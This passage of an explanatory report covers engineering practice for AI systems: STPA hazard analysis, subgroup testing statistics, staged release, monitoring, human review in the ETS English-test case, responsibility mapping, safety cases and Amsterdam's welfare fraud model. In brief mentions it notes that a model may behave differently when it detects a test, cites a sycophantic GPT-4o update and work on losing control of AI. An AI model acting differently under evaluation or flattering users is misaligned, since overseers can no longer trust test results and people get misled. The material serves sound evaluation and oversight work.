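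Recent uses of STPA tend to find problems in the organisation around the software. In 2025 a team at MIT used it to examine health software at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, including systems that advise clinicians. The team identified seven recurring weaknesses, including late or unused feedback, limited resources and clinical rules that nobody was responsible for. A 2025 MIT thesis on Japan's plans for semi-automatic high-speed trains found that a train could depart with an undetected passenger between its doors and the platform doors, even if no component had failed. Researchers have also begun to apply STPA to the most advanced AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses it to examine ways people could lose control of AI systems. These analyses found plausible hazards, but finding a hazard does not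 show that removing it would reduce injuries.

The cost is also uncertain. The fertiliser study suggests that STPA can be cheaper than HAZOP, but ICAO warns that very small organisations may struggle to find the staff time and may be unable to see processes that their contractors run. ICAO suggests that several organisations do the analysis together, which would also help with AI supply chains. Companies may have another reason to avoid the method. Participants in the aviation project said that firms had little incentive to show regulators a new method's findings, because new concerns could delay certification.

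### What analysts miss

Leveson attributes some of STPA's weaker results in published comparisons to inexperienced teams that performed it badly. If she is right, STPA's results depend heavily on who does the analysis. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to write scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers spot gaps.

Another check is to have two teams work separately, as the National Academies suggest for requirements. The overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many hazards there are:

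total hazards ≈ (number team A found × number team B found) / number both found

If one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30 and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is 60. The teams have found 50 between them, so about ten remain. If only five are on both lists, the estimate rises to 240, and the teams have yet to find most of the hazards. The formula assumes that the teams search independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. In practice both teams will tend to find the obvious hazards and overlook the same obscure ones, so the estimate will usually be too low.

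Whatever method they use, analysts can't list a cause that nobody imagines. The *STPA Handbook* analyzes an aircraft's brakes and lists a wet runway and a crosswind landing as reasons the controller might not register touchdown. Those were the conditions at Warsaw, but Leveson and Thomas were writing 25 years later and knew about such accidents. Their example therefore doesn't show whether analysts would have thought of both conditions when Airbus designed the A320.

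However, engineers can sometimes prevent a hazard without imagining its cause. An analyst who asked what would happen if the brakes stayed locked on the ground could have recommended an override for the crew without thinking of crosswinds. Speaking to claimants before stopping their money would protect the woman in hospital and people whose letters went astray for reasons nobody had listed. The rental company could have given its customers a code to start the car again, even though it could not have listed every way a parked car can move.

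## How engineers test, release, watch and assign responsibility for a system

Hazard analysis gives engineers a list of things to prevent, but they still have to find out whether their precautions work. They can learn some of this before release, some during a limited release, and the rest only once people depend on the system. The example at each stage is the eye-disease software from earlier sections, which has a separate data collector, trainer, integrator and clinic.

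### Testing the whole product and every group

Parts that each pass their own tests can still fail together, so testers need to run the whole product as it will be used with patients. For the eye-disease software, this means testing it with the clinic's own camera, the integrator's chosen alert threshold and the nurse who acts on the alerts, because a test of the model alone would miss the dust on the lens. According to *Safety*, the Carnegie Mellon chapter, a model cannot be unsafe by itself, because harm requires a product that acts on the world or a person who acts on the model's results. The US Food and Drug Administration therefore asks for a clinical trial of the whole product, as well as evidence that the model is accurate, when it approves new medical devices that use machine learning.

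Testers also need separate results for each group of patients, because a system can work badly for a small group without lowering the average much. If the software is right for 60% of a group that makes up 1% of patients, and for 95% of everyone else, its overall accuracy is still 94.65%.

A random test set of 1,000 patients will contain only about ten people from that group, which is too few to reveal much. The table shows how the 95% confidence intervals narrow as the test set includes more people from the group.

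| People tested from the group | Correct results | Plausible range for the true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 60% to 98% |
| 100 | 90 | 83% to 94% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88% to 92% |

To get 1,000 people from the group by chance, the data collector would need 100,000 patients. It is much cheaper to recruit them deliberately.

Having too few people from some groups in the data has already limited what researchers can conclude. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) examined models that read heart scans. One model appeared to work better for white patients than for Black or Asian patients, but the dataset contained too few Black and Asian patients to rule out chance. A hospital would be wrong to conclude from the lack of a significant difference that the model works equally well for all three groups. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in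 the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), which concerns AI-generated research data, warns that thirty people are too few to support a strong claim in either direction. It recommends choosing the groups before testing, based on the decision at stake, and reporting the worst group's result next to the average.

People also belong to several groups at once. Two sexes, five age bands, six ethnic groups and four kinds of camera make 240 combinations, so a test set of 1,000 patients averages about four per combination. The statistical toolbox *meval* (2025) lets users set a minimum size for the groups they examine, which keeps the work manageable but leaves the smallest groups unexamined.

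Making many comparisons also raises the chance of a false alarm. If testers make 20 independent comparisons where no real difference exists, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, they have a 64% chance of at least one. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares each group with all the other patients and applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, a difference counts only if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 0.25% of the time. The correction also makes real differences harder to detect, which is another reason to choose a few important groups in advance.

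### What a clean test supports

When testers find no harm in n independent cases, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of harm is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and carmakers use the same limit for test driving. The rule holds because, if the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no harm in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

| Cases without harm | Rate of harm they support |
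|---|---|
| 300 | Below 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | Below 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | Below 1 in 10,000 |

To make the last claim about a group that makes up 1% of patients, testers would need 30,000 people from that group, or about three million patients chosen at random.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies similar mathematics to tests in which researchers try to make a chatbot give harmful answers. One widely used set, AdvBench, has 520 prompts. If a chatbot gives no harmful answer to any of them, the rule of three supports a harmful-answer rate below about 0.6%. With a million such requests a day, the chatbot could still give more than 5,000 harmful answers daily.

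Kaur nevertheless argues that critics are wrong to dismiss such tests. They can be informative about common harms, even though they are nearly useless for rare ones. A clean result on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely if the true rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, so it is good evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it barely helps to distinguish those two rates.

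The calculation is valid only if the cases are independent and resemble real use. Testing a system on thirty thousand photographs from one clean camera would not show how it performs with a dusty one. Kaur adds that a model may behave differently when it detects a test, and more prompts of the same kind would not solve that problem.

### Releasing in stages

Few clinics can test a system on 30,000 patients before release, and even a large test will leave out some of the conditions of real use. A staged release limits how many people a hidden error can affect before anyone discovers it.

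Suppose a group of clinics plans to screen 10,000 patients a week with software that harms 1% of them by wrongly clearing them, and the harm takes eight weeks to appear. If the clinics started at full volume, they would screen 80,000 patients and harm about 800 before the first harm appeared.

Instead, they could cap the number of patients for 12 weeks at a time. By the end of each 12-week stage, they would know the outcomes of its first four weeks.

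| Stage | Patients a week | Patients screened | Outcomes known | Chance that a 1% harm has appeared | Chance that a 0.1% harm has appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,200 | 400 | 98% | 33% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 12,000 | 4,000 | Almost 100% | 98% |

A harm that affected 1% of patients would almost certainly appear in the first stage, where it would injure about 12 people. A harm that affected 0.1% might not appear until the second stage, by which time it would have injured about 13. Waiting for outcomes matters as much as the cap, because clinics that raised the cap after four weeks without reported problems would not yet have any outcomes to judge by.

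Limiting a release can also cause harm. If the clinics' existing method harms 2% of patients and the software harms only 1%, the two capped stages leave 226,800 people with the existing method, which harms about 2,270 more of them than the software would. A low cap makes most sense when the existing method works reasonably well or when the harm is permanent. If staff can undo a wrong decision quickly, they can start with more cases.

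A small release cannot reveal problems that occur only when many requests arrive together, such as the backlog of Waymos waiting for help in San Francisco. Engineers have to simulate those problems by sending hundreds of requests at once. A staged release also fails if the team measures the wrong outcome, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic GPT-4o update.

### Watching outcomes

After release, engineers usually monitor the health of the system, because computers record it automatically. Outcomes for people are harder to collect.

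| System health | Outcomes for people |
|---|---|
| Seconds needed to process a photograph | Days until a patient with the disease gets treatment |
| Share of the time that the software is running | What happened to patients whom the clinic could not screen |
| Accuracy on the original labelled photographs | Patients whom the software cleared but a doctor later diagnosed |
| Number of alerts sent | Waiting times for the specialist's other patients |

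Every measure in the left-hand column can look excellent while patients go blind. Accuracy on the original photographs is especially misleading because it stays the same unless someone changes the model, even if the clinics' patients and cameras change. The waiting times in the last row would reveal a side effect like the delays that gunshot alerts caused in Chicago.

Clinics normally send only flagged patients to a specialist, so they rarely learn about the people the software missed. They can correct this by also sending a random sample of the patients it cleared. If 0.5% of those patients have the disease, the specialist must examine about 600 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missed case. The random sample also provides training data that the software's own choices have not distorted, unlike the police records in the predictive policing model.

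Somebody then has to act on the results, and a team that decides in advance when to stop is less likely to talk itself into continuing. In the first stage of the example, the clinics could agree to suspend the software if four or more of the 400 known outcomes were harmful. They would then stop unnecessarily about 2% of the time if the true rate of harm were an acceptable 0.25%, and stop about 96% of the time if it were 2%.

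The person who applies the rule for stopping the system should not need permission from anyone who would lose money if it stopped, as the department behind Robodebt would have. The clinics also need a way to screen patients without the software, because otherwise stopping it will also cause harm.

Appeals and incident reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure, but only if staff record why each appeal succeeded and look for other people with the same problem. Organisations often neglect this work. Gemeente Utrecht's *Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes* (2025), a summary of an audit of the Dutch city's algorithms, reports that the city had a policy for using them responsibly but mostly did not follow up or monitor the risks it had identified.

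### The limits of human review

Many organisations rely on human reviewers to catch a system's mistakes. A British case shows why the reviewers themselves need testing.

In February 2014 a BBC documentary showed test centres using stand-ins to take spoken English tests for visa applicants. Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation behind the test, used voice-recognition software to look for the same voice on different candidates' recordings. Two trained listeners then independently checked each match. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019) gives the results.

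| Stage | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| Taken in the UK and overseas, 2011–2014 | 66,471 |
| Flagged by the software | 58,464 (88%) |
| Flags that the listeners confirmed | 33,735 (58% of flags) |
| UK tests that ETS finally called invalid | 33,663 (58% of UK tests) |
| UK tests that ETS finally called questionable | 22,476 (39%) |
| UK tests that ETS cleared | 2,222 (4%) |

The listeners rejected 42% of the flags, but their rejections rarely cleared anyone in the UK. ETS called most of the remaining tests questionable, and candidates with questionable results had to take another test and attend an interview if they wanted to extend their visas. If the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, could identify someone with an invalid result, it revoked their visa.

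Nobody knew how often the listeners were wrong. ETS had not used the software on this test before, and it ran no pilot and used no control group. It could have mixed in recordings from people whose identities it had verified and counted how many the listeners wrongly matched to someone else. Without that check, experts had to guess. An expert hired by the National Union of Students thought the software might be wrong in up to 20% of cases and the listeners in up to 30%. The Home Office's expert put the share of people wrongly accused at well below 1%, partly by borrowing an error rate from a different test. Neither expert knew which software ETS had used or how well the listeners performed.

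A second listener catches fewer errors if both listeners tend to make the same mistakes. If each wrongly confirms 20% of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on only 4%, but if bad sound misleads them in the same way, both could be wrong on as many as 20%. The students' expert said that half of the few recordings he heard were too poor for voice analysis. Checking every flag twice also took almost 117,000 checks, and ETS had to add about 70 people to its original team of 19.

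The National Audit Office concluded that widespread cheating had probably taken place, because candidates' marks were unusually high. But it found oddities that the Home Office had not investigated. For example, 100 of the "invalid" speaking tests had scores too low for study in the UK, which would be strange if fluent stand-ins had taken them.

By March 2019, people with invalid or questionable results had won about 3,700 of some 12,500 appeals. Many won on human rights grounds, so the number of wins does not measure the error rate. The Home Office had analysed only the first 385 appeals it lost. The person had proved their innocence in 17% of them, and the Home Office had failed to prove cheating in 57%. After 2016 it did not track why it lost appeals, so it missed its best chance to learn how often the review had failed.

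### Mapping who is responsible

A reviewer without the time or information to catch an error may still get the blame for it. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, describe a way to find such arrangements before an accident. They write each responsibility in the same form:

Actor (A) is responsible for Occurrence (O)

The actor can be a person, an organisation or an AI system. The occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission, marked with an asterisk if an AI system produces it. "Responsible" can mean that the actor has the task, helped to cause the result, is legally liable for it, or deserves moral praise or blame. An AI system can have a task and cause a result, but it cannot be liable or blameworthy.

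Analysts draw these statements as a diagram. Arrows connect the actors to their tasks and to the resources they use, such as datasets and warnings, and show who works under whom. In a self-driving test car, the driving software's task is to warn about a possible collision*, and the safety driver uses that warning to decide when to intervene. The analysts then apply guidewords to each task: insufficient, misassigned, overloaded, duplicated, missing, late and incorrect. By applying "late" to the warning task, they can see that a slow warning would leave the driver little time to act, even though other people designed the software. The fatal Uber crash in Tempe followed this pattern.

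Ryan and colleagues also applied the method to software they are developing to predict complications in people with type 2 diabetes. They found that somebody needed to take on the task of checking the software tools used to build the model. They noticed that many of their remedies for wrong predictions gave the doctor more to do, such as studying the software's explanation, talking to the patient and following up. Each remedy was sensible, but together they could overload the doctor, who would also be the easiest person to blame.

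The evidence for the method is limited. Ryan and colleagues mapped the Tempe crash after investigators had already explained it, and they say the method needs further validation. It is still a useful way to look for gaps. The table below applies its main ideas to the eye-disease software.

| Hazard | Who must know | Who can act | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training photographs include too few people from one group | The data collector, who must tell the trainer | The data collector, by photographing more of them | The trainer, for accepting the dataset |
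| Dust hides the signs of disease | The trainer, who must tell the integrator that the training photographs were clean | The integrator, by making the software reject specked photographs, and the clinic, by cleaning the lens | The integrator |
| Extra alerts delay urgent patients | The clinic, which sees the waiting list | The clinic, by adding staff, or the integrator, by changing the threshold | The clinic |
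| An update makes the model worse for one group | The trainer, who must tell the integrator what has changed | The integrator, by testing the update before installing it | The integrator |
| The software clears people who have the disease | The clinic, which must send later diagnoses to the trainer | The clinic, by examining a random sample, and the trainer, by improving the model | The clinic for finding the errors, and the trainer for correcting them |

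"Answers" here means having a duty to explain and correct the problem, not legal liability. Each organisation should name a person for every row in which it appears. Engineers can then use the guidewords to test the table itself. For instance, if the clinic has no one to collect later diagnoses, the last row has a missing task.

### Contracts, documents and safety cases

A responsibility map has little effect until the organisations agree to follow it. Their contracts can require the trainer to announce updates a month in advance, the integrator to keep old versions, and the clinic to return later diagnoses. Documentation gives each organisation the facts it needs, such as the condition of the training photographs. An impact assessment is meant to identify who could be harmed, including people who never use the system. Organisations can easily treat these assessments as a formality, and Utrecht's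 auditors recommended making the city's ethics assessments less optional.

A safety case combines this material into a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In this example, the main claim might be that the software is safe enough to screen adults with one model of camera at clinics where a specialist can see them within two weeks. The integrator would break this claim into smaller ones.

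| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The software recognises the disease in ordinary clinics | Test results for each clinic and group of patients | A clinic buys a different camera |
| Clinics find out when it misses people | Specialist examinations of randomly chosen patients whom it cleared | A clinic stops taking the sample |
| Clinics can stop using it safely | A rehearsal with the software switched off | A clinic loses its specialist |

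The last column matters because a safety case can go out of date even if nobody changes the software. Ryan and colleagues point out that a safety case is useful before an accident, when it assigns the work of reducing risks, and afterwards, when a court may use it to find out what went wrong.

The company that writes a safety case usually wants to sell the product, so it has a reason to look for favourable evidence. An independent reviewer should look for evidence against each claim. Kaur's calculations offer one way to do this. Summarising or rescoring a test cannot make it more informative, so 520 clean prompts remain weak evidence about a one-in-a-million harm, however the safety case presents them.

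### Amsterdam's welfare model

Outsiders have rarely measured whether these practices prevent harm. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), which audits a public employment agency's system using five years of real decisions, notes that few public-sector systems in use have had an independent evaluation. One of the most detailed accounts is of Smart Check, a model that Amsterdam began designing in 2019 to select welfare applications for investigation.

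Amsterdam's welfare investigators can demand bank records and visit applicants at home, and more than half of their investigations of applications find nothing wrong. The city wanted to use a model to investigate fewer people and find more errors, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). It chose a type of model whose scores staff could explain, and used 15 characteristics of applicants, leaving out gender, nationality and age. It assessed the model's effects on privacy and human rights, and consulted outside experts and a council of 15 people that included welfare recipients. The council persuaded the city to drop some characteristics but opposed the project, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

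Amsterdam had to choose a definition of fairness for its welfare fraud model. It wanted the same share of applicants in each group to be wrongly flagged, so that needless investigations were spread equally. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* shows that this choice affected which group the model seemed biased against. The first version wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch applicants, so by the city's definition it was biased against foreigners. But among the people it flagged, 33.3% of the non-Dutch and 39.6% of the Dutch had done nothing wrong, which suggests a bias against Dutch applicants.

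These figures came from a trial that did not affect applicants. The city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch people.

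To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones. It did the reverse for cases that had not deserved investigation. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared, but the model became less fair to parents.

In mid-2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. The model flagged more people than the city had expected and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. The two accounts differ on whether caseworkers also screened these applications. Lighthouse Reports says they did not, in which case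 the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' earlier work.

The training data is probably part of the explanation. More than half of the cases in it had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the city set the threshold for flagging too low, but this does not explain why the bias changed direction. Chance may also have contributed. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of 800 women and 12.3% of 800 men, a relative gap of 22%, z would be about 1.6, below the 1.96 usually required for statistical significance. Chance could also partly explain the earlier result that seemed to show the model was fair.

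Some of the team wanted another year to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a model with "enormous bias". The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

Those involved drew different lessons. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, thought that no technical correction could make it right to judge applicants by other people's past behaviour. He suggested looking for people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, thought that officials had used procedures to avoid political questions, such as when profiling is justified. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that stopping the project was also a choice, because it sent applicants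 back to caseworkers, who had their own biases.

Later research supports parts of the critics' case. Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist in Eindhoven, concluded in a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights that statistical fairness methods can measure a difference between groups but cannot determine whether it is justified. In *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, she told Cursor, the university's news site, that the cost of doing the work properly may make it better to prevent fraud in other ways. Safeguards may also do little to increase trust among the people affected. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study of benefit recipients in which a hypothetical right of appeal increased their trust in AI only slightly.

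Amsterdam's limited pilot worked better than its other precautions. The bias tests and reweighting did not produce a fair model, and the explainable design did not make it accurate. The pilot exposed these problems after 1,600 applications instead of tens of thousands, and someone with the authority to stop the model did so. But some of those applicants faced needless investigations, and the city could have learned some of the same things from a second trial without consequences for applicants.

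The city handled the model's retirement less carefully. It went back to a process it had found to be biased in its own tests, and by 2025 it had repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, lists Smart Check as out of use but omits the pilot's results. In September 2025 the entry still contained the city's earlier claims that the model treated most groups more equally than the existing process did and judged applications better than staff. An official from another city who relied on the entry might decide to build the same kind of model.
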